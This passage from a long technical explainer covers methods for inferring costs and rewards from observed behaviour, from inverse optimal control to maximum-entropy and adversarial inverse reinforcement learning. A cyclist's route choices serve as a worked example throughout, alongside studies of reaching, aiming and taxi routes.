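| Residual: smallest squared errors in the conditions | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Nested: smallest squared distance between predicted and recorded positions | 0.5 | 0.45 |

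The residual method does worse here because it uses changes in corrections, which are themselves changes in position, so one misreading affects several terms. If the same misreading occurs at the third or fourth position instead, both methods are off by about 0.04 to 0.06. But recording more rides doesn't remove the residual method's error, because each misread position enters both sides of its equation and the errors don't average out.

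Residual methods also depend heavily on which part of a movement the observer records. A cyclist who is already riding straight along her line has x = 0 and u = 0, which satisfies the condition for any weights. Jin and colleagues simulated a system that did most of its moving in the first 10 of 100 steps. A standard residual method found the three correct weights after 25 steps if the recording began at step 1, but needed about 60 if it began at step 3. With later starts, it settled on wrong weights, one of them negative, until the recording reached the end of the movement.

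The standard method had trouble because it ignored what happened after the recording stopped. Jin and colleagues added unknowns to represent the effect of the present state on later costs, and then about 20 steps were enough from any starting point. Their equations can also be used to check the list of features. If the list leaves out something that matters, usually no weights satisfy all the equations once the recording is long enough. If two combinations of features in the list explain the movement equally well, the equations have more than one solution, and recording more of the same movement won't reveal which is correct.

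A more recent algorithm, from Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti's *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025), still solves forward problems but is designed to learn more from each one. It starts with small weights and computes the best movement under them. It then changes the weights to make the demonstrated movement more probable than the computed one. If the new weights produce a movement closer to the demonstration, in its features or its total cost, the algorithm keeps the change. Otherwise, it tries a change a quarter as large.

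Mehrdad and colleagues tested the algorithm in three simulated tasks where a point had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The algorithm needed one demonstration and six, two and two rounds of changes. They also tested two older algorithms, one of which never learned to avoid the obstacles. The other put so much weight on avoiding them in one task that movements starting behind the obstacles never reached the target. A computer generated all the demonstrations using known weights, so Mehrdad and colleagues have not yet shown how the algorithm performs with the variability of human movement.

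### Almost any steering is optimal for something

Both methods find the best-fitting weights, but two old results from control theory show that a good fit can provide little information about a person's objective.

The first is Kalman's condition for a stable control law to be optimal for some quadratic cost. If we cut the feedback loop where the control enters the system and send in a signal of some frequency, a signal comes back round the loop. The *return difference* is the signal sent in minus the signal that comes back, divided by the signal sent in. The law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if the size of the return difference is at least 1 at every frequency. This means that the feedback must never magnify the effect of variations in the system's components.

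If the cyclist steers continuously, moving back towards her line at a speed of k times her distance from it, the squared size of her return difference at frequency ω is 1 + k²/ω². This is always more than 1, so her steering is optimal for some cost for any positive k.

The condition does rule out some behaviour in more complicated systems, and the half-second version has a similar limit. A rider who corrects 120% of her error overshoots the line each time but still gets closer to it. The formula gives her a ratio of 1.44 / (−0.2) = −7.2, which would mean that she enjoys being off the line or steering, so no cost that penalises both can explain her behaviour.

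Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that even this limit disappears if the cost may include a *cross term*, which multiplies the state by the control. Every linear feedback law is then optimal for some quadratic cost. For the cyclist, such a cost is easy to construct:

(u + kx)² = k² x² + 2k xu + u²

This is zero when u = −kx and positive otherwise, so her own behaviour minimises it. That holds whether k is 0.5, 1.2 or 30, even though a k of 30 would put her in the canal within seconds. Kreindler and Jameson also showed that the result extends to sufficiently smooth linear controllers with internal memory if the cost may include how fast the control changes.

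The cross-term cost only restates the rider's habit, so finding that her steering is optimal for some cost is weak evidence that she has an objective. The evidence is stronger if the possible costs are restricted in advance, as Obermayer and Muckler did, and stronger still if the fitted cost predicts her behaviour when conditions change. Suppose she corrects half her error, and then loads her bicycle so heavily that steering takes twice the effort. If her cost is q x² + r u², the ratio q/r falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and solving k² / (1 − k) = 0.25 predicts that she will correct 39% of her error. A cost that only penalises departures from her habit predicts that she will still correct half.

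### What people seem to minimise

Experimenters can test the assumption that the cost is quadratic. Suppose a toy gun has a skewed error, with 80% of shots landing 1 cm left of the aim and 20% landing 4 cm right. A person who wants to minimise the average squared miss should aim straight at the target. One who wants to minimise the average distance should aim 1 cm to the right, so that 80% of shots hit and the rest miss by 5 cm. If the cost is the miss raised to the power 1.5, the best aim is 0.71 cm to the right. Experimenters can therefore use a person's aim to infer how quickly their cost rises with the size of the miss.

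In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert used skewed errors in this way in an aiming task with a virtual pea-shooter. People behaved as if the cost of an error rose roughly with its square for small errors, but more slowly for large ones. A quadratic cost is therefore a reasonable approximation for small errors, but it overestimates how much people will do to avoid a rare large one.

The result may depend on the feedback people receive. Someone who learns only whether each shot hit would also do best to aim 1 cm to the right, but for a different reason. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* separates the case where the cost depends on the size of an error from the case where it depends on the chance of a reward.

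People also care about things the experimenter did not ask for. In *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction*, the explicit goal was to finish as close to a target as possible, but people whose movement had been disturbed seemed to weigh something else as well. The paper explains this with a second cost for moving away from the disturbed endpoint, perhaps because an unplanned correction takes effort. An observer who assumed that people had adopted only the stated goal would have attributed the remaining error to poor eyesight or clumsiness.

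Berret and colleagues looked for the costs behind arm movements. Many had already been proposed, but when people reach for a point, quite different costs predict almost the same path. The researchers therefore replaced the point with a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall, for which different costs predicted different places to touch. Twenty people closed their eyes and quickly touched the bar wherever they liked, 20 times from each of five starting postures, for 2,000 movements in all.

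A nested method then searched for the best mixture of eight candidate costs, including mechanical energy, the smoothness of the hand's path, the smoothness of the joints' rotation and the activity of the nerves driving the muscles. For 15 of the 20 people, the best mixture consisted mainly of energy and joint smoothness. On average across all 20, energy contributed about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness about 35%. Each person's average error in the predicted paths was between 1.7 and 6.5 cm.

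These percentages are shares of the total cost, not weights, because weights depend on units. One candidate had a sizeable weight for the most typical person but contributed less than 1% of that person's cost. The cyclist's weights could mislead in the same way. A junction counts four times as much as a minute, but minutes make up 10 of the 16 units of cost on route A.

Berret and colleagues then used one fixed mixture for everybody and compared it with each cost alone. On average, the mixture's paths were closest to the real ones, and only the mixture predicted their curvature well. But joint smoothness alone better predicted where people touched the bar, with an average error of about 5 cm, compared with 8 cm for the mixture and 11 cm for energy alone. The mixture also had an advantage because its proportions came from the same movements it was tested on.

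A later reaching study, *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, found less benefit from mixing costs. The best mixture's predictions were off by 5.5 cm on average. Those of a purely kinematic cost, which depends on the motion but not on the forces that produce it, were off by 6.2 cm, which was not significantly different. Energy alone was off by 15.5 cm. Both experiments therefore give good support for some kind of smoothness cost, but the case for adding energy seems to depend on the task.

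Roboticists have also applied the nested method to walking. They fitted a cost function to motion-capture recordings of people walking to a given position and heading, then used that function to plan natural-looking paths for the humanoid robot HRP-2.

It isn't obvious how to score such a path. *Generation of human walking paths* compares a new method of solving the inverse problem with two existing ones, using volunteers' recorded walks. The new method did better on the discrete Fréchet distance, which is roughly the length of the shortest leash that could connect two walkers, one on each path, as they go from start to finish without going backwards. But a path that is always 10 cm too far to the left can have the same score as one that wobbles by 10 cm, although they suggest different mistakes in the cost function.

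### Separating noise from cost

The methods so far mostly treat variation in movement as a nuisance. But people know that their movements are unreliable, and they allow for it. Random gusts of wind don't change the fraction of her error that the cyclist should correct, because they are equally strong whatever she does. Errors in her own steering do, because larger muscle commands produce larger errors. If the random error in each correction has a standard deviation of c times its size, the earlier derivation gives

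q / r = k² / (1 − k (1 + c²))

With c = 0.5, a rider who corrects half her error has a ratio of 0.25 / 0.375 = 0.67. She corrects cautiously because a large correction might go wrong. An observer who leaves out this noise infers a ratio of 0.5 and underestimates how much she cares about staying on the line.

*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) includes such noise in the inference and accounts for the person acting on what she perceives, not on her exact position. For each guess at the weights, the algorithm computes how a person with those weights would interpret what she sees and how she would move. It then steps through the recording, updating an estimate of where she thinks she is and calculating how probable her next recorded position was. The best weights are those that make the whole recording most probable. This nested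 method took about a second per guess for a simple reaching task.

Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated reaches with unknown weights on the hand's final speed, its final acceleration, and effort. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027. It rose to 1.766 when they ignored the noise that grows with the motor command, and to 0.702 when they replaced that noise with constant noise of the right average size. Accurate estimates therefore require modelling how the noise varies with the command, as well as its average size.

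They also fitted the model to real reaches by a rhesus monkey, and movements simulated from the fitted costs looked convincingly like the real ones. But nobody knows the monkey's true costs, and Kreindler and Jameson's result makes this resemblance weaker evidence that the fitted costs are right. They also gave the algorithm the monkey's noise characteristics in advance. This is reasonable in a laboratory that has measured them, but someone observing the cyclist would usually have to estimate them.

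In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) estimate the noise and the costs together and allow for nonlinear dynamics, such as those of a jointed arm. They compare their method with one that adds randomness to the person's choices but does not model perception. The table gives the median error in the estimates as a percentage of the true value.

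| Simulated task | With a model of perception | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Navigating to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

The errors cover both costs and noise, and the older method was designed to estimate only costs, so the gap for costs alone is probably smaller. The simulated people also perceived and acted as the method assumes. The results therefore show that the recordings contain enough information to separate noise from cost when the model is right, but they don't test the model on real people.

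The clearest example is a simulated room with a light on one side. An agent has to reach a target in the dark part, and the further it is from the light, the less accurately it can tell where it is. It first goes towards the light, away from the target, to find out its position, and then heads for the target. The agent has no preference for the light, though an observer might infer one from the detour. From 100 recorded trips, Straub and colleagues recovered values close to the truth for both the preference and the uncertainty, while the method without a model of perception produced a false preference for the bright side to account for the detour.

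The cyclist may similarly drift towards the only working lamp on a dark towpath. If the observer records this as a preference for that side of the path, a route planner that uses the record will keep sending her past lamps. The observer could test this interpretation by lending her a brighter headlight. If she then rides past the lamp without drifting, she had only wanted to see where she was going.

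## Estimating a reward function from sequences of choices

The cyclist adjusts her steering constantly but chooses a street only at forks, and one turn can commit her to a busy junction several streets later. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from sequences of choices like these. Researchers developed its classical methods between 2000 and 2008, mostly by fixing weaknesses in earlier methods.

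### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Suppose each state has a reward that doesn't depend on what the person does there, and write these rewards as a list R. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities when she takes her usual action in every state, and Pₐ the matrix when she takes some other action a. Her policy is optimal if and only if, for every a,

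(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value V of each state if she keeps to her policy, because V = R + γP₁V. The first bracket compares the states that the two actions lead to. Her usual action must therefore lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. The reward of the present state cancels, as Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, because she collects it whatever she does.

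If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. A constant reward also satisfies it, because all states are then equally valuable.

Among the reward functions that pass, Ng and Russell looked for the one that makes the person's action better than the next-best action by the largest margin. The Gradient explains that this needs a limit on the size of the rewards, which stops the margin from growing without end, and a penalty on their total size, which pushes most of them to zero. The problem is then a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

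This rule may give a poor answer. If the cyclist always takes route B over route A, the margin is 2j − 6m, where m is her cost per minute and j her cost per junction. If both costs must lie between 0 and 1, the margin is largest at j = 1 and m = 0. A planner with those weights would add two hours to her ride to avoid one junction. Subtracting a penalty of λ(m + j) from the margin doesn't help, because the answer stays the same when λ is below 2 and becomes m = j = 0, the zero reward again, when λ is above 2.

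Observing more choices narrows the range. Suppose route B closes for repairs and the only alternative to A is a detour that takes 30 minutes and crosses 1 junction. If she always takes A over the detour, then 10m − 2j ≥ 0, which narrows the range to between 3 and 5 minutes per junction. Maximising the smaller of the two margins gives the correct value, 4 minutes. Maximising their sum gives 3, which would make her indifferent between A and B. Her choices are consistent with both estimates, so they don't favour either rule.

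The method also assumes that she never makes a mistake. A single trip on A would imply that the two routes are equally good, leaving no margin to maximise.

### Matching feature totals

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) pursued the more modest goal of finding a policy that does as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward function, whether or not the method recovers that function.

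If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy π is w · μ(π), where w is the list of weights and μ(π) is the list of expected feature totals. If the cyclist takes B on 73 mornings out of 100 and A on the other 27, she averages 24.38 minutes and 1.54 junctions. Any policy with the same averages has the same value to her.

A policy with nearly the same totals has nearly the same value. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's totals, and suppose that μ(π) is within a distance ε of them. Then

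|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The double bars mean the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that their length is at most 1. The proof works for any such weights, so it doesn't require knowing the true ones. The cyclist's weights have a length of √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.06. If a planner's averages are off by 0.3 minutes and 0.4 junctions, a distance of 0.5, the cyclist loses at most 2.06 × 0.5 = 1.03 per ride. Weighting each error separately gives a tighter bound of 0.5 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.95.

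To find a policy that matches, their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute the feature totals of every policy found so far, starting with an arbitrary one.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats all these policies by the largest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the listed policies has totals within ε of the demonstrator's. At the start of each trip, the machine can draw one policy at random using the mixture's probabilities. Alternatively, a person can look through the list and pick one.

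A simpler version sets the weights to the demonstrator's totals minus those of the closest mixture so far. For the cyclist, suppose we start from route A, which takes 20 minutes and has 3 junctions. The weights are then +4.38 for minutes and −1.46 for junctions, which makes B the better route. Mixing 73% B with 27% A matches the cyclist's averages exactly, so the algorithm stops after one round.

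The guarantee holds, but the weights imply that she enjoys long rides. If a new 60-minute route with 1 junction opened, a planner using these weights would send her that way every morning. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the true reward. The mixture also reproduces her mistakes, so it is worth −15.27 to her on average, while taking B every day would be worth −15.

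Abbeel and Ng also prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and that with probability 1 − δ it comes within ε of the demonstrator if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features. Suppose we want 95% confidence that the loss is at most a tenth of the largest possible total reward. With 2 features, the formula asks for about 1,750 demonstrations, and with 64 features for about 100,000.

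In practice, far fewer demonstrations can be enough. In one experiment, an agent moved around a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which gave rewards, and 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more or never came as close.

They also drove a simulated car on a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles, including avoiding collisions, hitting as many cars as possible ("nasty"), and staying in the middle lane regardless of other cars. After 30 rounds for each style, they picked a policy by inspection. The nasty demonstrator was colliding with another car 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%. The results show that the method will imitate a dangerous driver as readily as a careful one. The learned weight on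 collisions was positive for the nasty style, negative for the careful one and close to zero for the middle-lane one. These weights are sensible, although the theory doesn't guarantee them.

### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept every possible reward and calculated how probable each one is. They start with a *prior*, the probability of each reward before seeing any behaviour. They then multiply it by the probability of the observed actions under that reward:

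P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × exp(β Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R))/Z(R)

Q* is the value of each action if the person acts perfectly afterwards, and Z(R) makes the probabilities of the possible actions sum to 1. This model treats the person as noisily rational, so an occasional bad turn no longer rules out the true reward. The resulting probability distribution over reward functions is called the *posterior*.

Suppose the observer knows that the cyclist's cost per minute is 0.5, assumes β = 1, and thinks it equally likely that a junction is worth 2, 4 or 6 minutes to her. She takes B twice, then A once.

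| Value of avoiding a junction | Chance of taking B | Chance of B, B, A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 27% | 5.3% | 22% |
| 4 minutes | 73% | 14.4% | 60% |
| 6 minutes | 95% | 4.3% | 18% |

Three rides favour the right answer but leave it uncertain. After 100 rides, 73 of them on B, the posterior probability of 4 minutes exceeds 99.9%.

The prior can represent what the observer already knows. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero if most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at low and high rewards if the person is probably heading for a few goals. In an adventure game, they use a prior that links the rewards of similar states, because whether a door is locked hardly matters once the player has the treasure.

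Ramachandran and Amir also prove that when the behaviour is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's answer is the single most probable reward under a prior that favours values near zero. The margin rule therefore implicitly assumes that people's rewards tend to be near zero. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean, because the highest point of a posterior with several peaks may represent it badly.

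The mean reward is also the right one to plan with, because the best policy for it has the smallest expected regret. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over the possible rewards equals its value under the mean reward. After the three rides above, the mean value of avoiding a junction is 3.9 minutes. If roadworks add 5 minutes to B, the planner should choose A, even though there is an 18% chance that she would prefer B.

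With more than a few rewards to consider, the observer has to sample from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm starts from a random reward and proposes a small change to it. It always accepts the change if the new reward is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the old one's. After enough steps, it visits each reward about in proportion to its posterior probability. Computing Q* takes the most computation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the basic method has to solve the forward problem at every step, perhaps thousands of times. Ramachandran and Amir reduce the work by keeping the current best policy and revising it only when a new reward makes some other action better.

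In their tests, on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states, the posterior mean was closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's estimate and led to better policies. The comparison somewhat favoured the posterior mean, because Ng and Russell's method assumes perfect agents and the simulated ones were deliberately imperfect, though real demonstrators are imperfect too.

### Maximum entropy over whole routes

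Ramachandran and Amir's model treats each turn as a separate choice. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates a problem with this using three equally good routes. One side of the first fork leads straight to the destination, and the other forks again into two routes. The model gives the first route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. On the return journey the forks come in a different order, so the probabilities change although the roads are the same.

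The best route may not be the most likely. If the direct route takes a minute longer than the other two, and so is worth 0.5 less to the cyclist, the model still gives it a probability of 38%, compared with 31% for each of the better routes.

Ziebart and colleagues assign probabilities to whole routes instead. Like Abbeel and Ng, they require the expected feature totals to match the observed ones. With more than a few routes, many mixtures satisfy this requirement, so they choose the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

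maximise −Σ P(route) ln P(route), subject to Σ P(route) f(route) = observed average of f

where f(route) is the list of a route's feature totals. The idea is to add no preference that the data doesn't require. We can solve this by attaching a multiplier θ to each feature and setting the derivative to zero, which gives ln P(route) = θ · f(route) + constant, and therefore

P(route) = exp(θ · f(route)) / Z

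Z is the sum of the exponentials over all routes. The multipliers are the reward weights. Routes with equal rewards have equal probabilities, so each of the three routes has probability one third.

I don't think this is an improvement for everyone. A cyclist who chooses between complete routes on a map may well behave this way, but someone who decides at each fork has no reason to favour the side that leads to more routes, as noted earlier for the model in which people value having options.

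### Estimating the cyclist's weights

With two routes at a time, we can find the weights by hand, as with the roadworks earlier. The cyclist again takes B rather than A on 73 mornings out of 100. On another 100 mornings she chooses between A and the detour and takes the detour 27 times. With β = 1, this gives:

2j − 6m = ln(73/27) ≈ 1

2j − 10m = ln(27/73) ≈ −1

Subtracting gives 4m = 2, so m = 0.5 and j = 2, the same weights as before.

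For larger problems, a computer looks for the weights that make the observed routes most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is

observed feature total − expected feature total

If we guess that m = 0.5 and j = 1.5, the model predicts that she takes B on 50 mornings and the detour on 12.

| Total over 200 mornings | Observed | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
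| Minutes | 4,708 | 4,419 | +289 |
| Junctions | 400 | 476 | −76 |

She rode for longer and crossed fewer junctions than the model predicted, so the next guess should have a lower cost per minute and a higher cost per junction. This moves the cost per minute away from its correct value, but later steps bring it back. When the journeys have no random outcomes, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is a global maximum, so small enough steps lead to the best weights. At those weights, the predicted feature totals match the observed ones, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies.

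A city has far too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected totals in two passes over the road network. The *backward pass* starts at the destination, where Z = 1, and works back:

Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) × Z(next state)

Z(s) is then the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all routes from s to the destination. The probability of taking a turn at s is the fraction of Z(s) that comes from routes beginning with that turn. The *forward pass* starts with a probability of 1 at home and divides it among the turns at each fork in these proportions, which gives the expected number of visits to each street. Multiplying each street's features by its expected visits and adding up the results gives the expected feature totals.

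Suppose all three routes are open, and B and the detour share a street before they separate. Relative to A, the rewards are 0 for A, +1 for B and −1 for the detour. At the second fork, Z = e¹ + e⁻¹ ≈ 3.09. At the first fork, Z = 3.09 + 1 = 4.09. At the first fork, she turns towards the second with a probability of 3.09/4.09 ≈ 76%, and there she takes B with a probability of 2.72/3.09 ≈ 88%. Overall, she takes B on about 67% of mornings, A on 24% and the detour on 9%, and averages 24.9 minutes and 1.5 junctions.

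When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 method is only an approximation. It averages exponentials, which gives too much weight to lucky outcomes. The swing bridge delays B by 10 minutes one morning in ten, so it should lower the route's value by 0.5. The method lowers it by only −ln(0.9 + 0.1e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.1, as if the average delay were about 13 seconds instead of a minute. Rawat and Rust describe this as a bias towards risk. Ziebart and two of the same colleagues corrected it in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices.

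### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the roads and turns on a route. After removing trips that were very short, circular or noisy, they used a fifth of the trips to estimate one set of feature weights for all the drivers. They then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

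| Method | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn choice, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Turn-by-turn choice, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did significantly better than every other method, but it beat turn-by-turn choice by only about 1 percentage point of distance. Most of the improvement over predicting the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences at all. Almost half of the trips still differed from the prediction over more than a tenth of their length. Some of those drivers may have known about traffic or had passengers who preferred another route, and the features included neither.

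The advantage was larger in the probabilities the models assigned to the routes drivers took. The average log-probability was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under turn-by-turn choice, so a typical route was almost three times as probable under the first. These probabilities matter for questions such as how likely a driver is to use a particular street. The maximum entropy model can also infer an unknown destination from part of a trip, because a taxi heading west is probably not going somewhere in the east.

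### The same model in economics

Economists had been using nearly the same model since the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. In Rust's version, the factors that only the person can see, such as a headwind or an errand, add a term ε(a) to the reward r(s, a) for each action. If these terms are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are those of noisily rational choice, and with the scale set to 1 the value of a state satisfies

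V(s) = ln Σ exp( r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) )

Rawat and Rust show that maximum causal entropy leads to the same equation. When outcomes are certain and γ = 1, the equation is the logarithm of the backward pass. When outcomes are uncertain, it averages the values themselves, so the swing bridge lowers the value by the full 0.5. In both fields, the slope of the likelihood is the observed minus the expected feature totals, so the same data gives the same weights. By contrast, Ramachandran and Amir's model isn't fully consistent, because in it someone who makes noisy choices now expects to choose perfectly later.

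The two fields interpret the randomness differently, which can reverse the advice. If the cyclist's 27 trips on A were mistakes, her choices are worth −15.27 on average, and a planner that always sends her down B improves this by 0.27. If she had good reasons that the observer couldn't see, her choices are worth ln(e⁻¹⁵ + e⁻¹⁶) ≈ −14.69, and the same planner makes her worse off by 0.31. The record of her routes is the same in both cases, so the programmer has to ask her why she took A.

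Economists also routinely report *standard errors*, which measure how much an estimate would typically vary across samples of the same size. For a log-odds based on 73 choices against 27, the standard error is √(1/73 + 1/27) ≈ 0.23. Carrying this error through the cyclist's two equations gives the following results.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per minute | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
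| Cost per junction | 2.0 | 0.33 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Minutes she would ride to avoid a junction | 4.0 | 0.16 | 3.7 to 4.3 |

The last row is the most precise because errors in the two costs tend to go in the same direction and mostly cancel in the ratio. It is also the row the planner needs. When roadworks add 5 minutes to B, she should stay on B only if a junction is worth at least 5.5 minutes to her. Her own stated range of 3 to 6 minutes couldn't settle this, but the estimated interval can. However, the standard errors cover only chance variation in her choices and would be just as small if the model of how she chooses were wrong.

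The most direct way to estimate the weights, nested fixed point, solves the equation for V again for every guess of the weights. Economists have also developed faster methods. Hotz and Miller's two-step method first records how often people take each action in each state, then uses these frequencies to calculate future values without searching for the best policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of K features, this requires solving K + 1 sets of linear equations once. The estimates are less precise, because the frequencies are unreliable in states that people rarely visit. A later method alternates between updating the weights and updating the choice probabilities. If it converges, it gives the same answer as nested fixed point, usually with less computing.

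Economists can sometimes check a forecast against an experiment. Rawat and Rust cite work by Todd and Wolpin, who estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group.

Machine-learning researchers have developed methods that handle far more states than economists could, some of which represent the reward with a neural network. Such flexible methods generally haven't come with valid standard errors. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) derive confidence intervals that allow for a flexible reward.

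They show that the logarithm of the choice probabilities can stand in for the reward when comparing policies in the same environment. For the cyclist, ln 0.73 − ln 0.27 ≈ 1, so B is better than A by about 1. This comparison doesn't require features, but by itself it can't show how much of the difference comes from minutes and how much from junctions. The intervals are valid for large samples, and the theory assumes that people take every available action at least occasionally.

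### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the programmer needs the reward itself or only a policy that performs well.

| Situation | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, near-optimal behaviour and a small problem | Maximum margin | The margin rule may pick the wrong reward |
| The machine only has to match the demonstrator in the same environment | Matching feature totals | The weights may be meaningless, and the machine copies mistakes |
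| Few demonstrations, but useful prior knowledge | Bayesian | Slow when there are many states |
| Many recorded journeys with predictable outcomes | Maximum entropy | Favours parts of the network with more routes |
| Chance affects the outcomes | Maximum causal entropy | Needs accurate transition probabilities |
| A forecast under new conditions, with standard errors | Dynamic discrete choice | Relies on assumptions about the factors the observer can't see |

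These categories overlap. A programmer can put a prior on the weights of a maximum-entropy model, or calculate their standard errors with the economists' formulas. For two features and 200 choices between pairs of routes, ordinary logit regression in a statistics package is enough. The programmer should spend the time saved finding out which routes the cyclist knew about and why she sometimes took A.

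## Estimating complex rewards from large datasets

The classical methods easily handle one cyclist, two features and a few hundred rides. Two problems make them impractical for a worldwide road network or a robot that sees through a camera.

One difficulty is the computation needed to solve the forward problem again for each new guess at the weights. If a robot's state consists of 6 continuous measurements and the observer divides each into 10 levels, there are a million states. With 12 measurements there are a trillion. Rawat and Rust note that the operations in one round of updating the values can grow with the square of the number of states, and each guess needs many rounds.

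Somebody also has to think of the features. Ziebart and colleagues described Pittsburgh's roads with 22 features, but nobody can list everything that matters in a camera image. A neural network can compute its own features from raw data, but the observer then loses the guarantee that small steps lead to the best weights.

### Sampling routes instead of planning

In 2016, Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel combined a neural reward with the maximum-entropy likelihood in a method called *guided cost learning*. The likelihood requires an average over every possible route. As Rawat and Rust explain, guided cost learning estimates this average from routes that a partly trained policy proposes, and gives each proposed route a weight of

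exp(reward of the route) / probability that the policy proposes it

Suppose that, under the current guess, route B scores 1 more than A and the detour scores 1 less, and the policy proposes all three equally often. The weights of A, B and the detour are then in the ratio 1 : 2.72 : 0.37, so their probabilities are 24%, 67% and 9%. The two passes over the road network gave the same figures, but they needed a complete map.

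The estimate is poor if the policy rarely samples good routes. If it samples route B once in 1,000 tries, a set of 500 samples will probably miss it. Guided cost learning therefore keeps improving the policy as the reward changes. It trains the policy for only a few steps each time, because training it fully would bring back the computation that planning requires.

### Adversarial training

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced *generative adversarial imitation learning* in the same year. It trains two models against each other. A *discriminator* looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the person and not from the machine. The machine's policy learns by trial and error to take actions that the discriminator attributes to the person. The best possible discriminator gives

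D = person's frequency / (person's frequency + policy's frequency)

The cyclist takes route B on 73% of mornings. The table shows D for each route at the start of training, when the policy picks at random, and at the end, when it matches her choices.

| Route | D when the policy takes B half the time | D when the policy takes B 73% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.5 |

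At first the discriminator favours route B, which pushes the policy towards B. Once the policy matches the cyclist's choices, D is 0.5 for both routes and no longer shows which one she prefers. The programmer then has a good imitation of the cyclist but no reward to use when roadworks begin.

Saving an earlier discriminator wouldn't help much, because D depends on how often the person and the policy reach each place, which in turn depends on the roads as they were during training. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which a simulated four-legged ant trained in this way could not move properly after the experimenters disabled two of its legs.

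In 2018, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine changed the discriminator so that it would leave a reward behind. Their version, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, uses

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes the action. When the policy matches the cyclist, D is still 0.5, but this now requires exp(f) to equal π. So f is ln 0.73 ≈ −0.31 for B and ln 0.27 ≈ −1.31 for A, and the difference of 1 between the routes survives.

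At a fork, however, f mixes the reward for the next street with the value of everything beyond it. Fu and colleagues separated them by writing

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

They proved that, at the optimum, g is the true reward plus a constant if each action in a given state has only one possible outcome and the reward depends only on the state. With this reward, the ant with two disabled legs learned to crawl.

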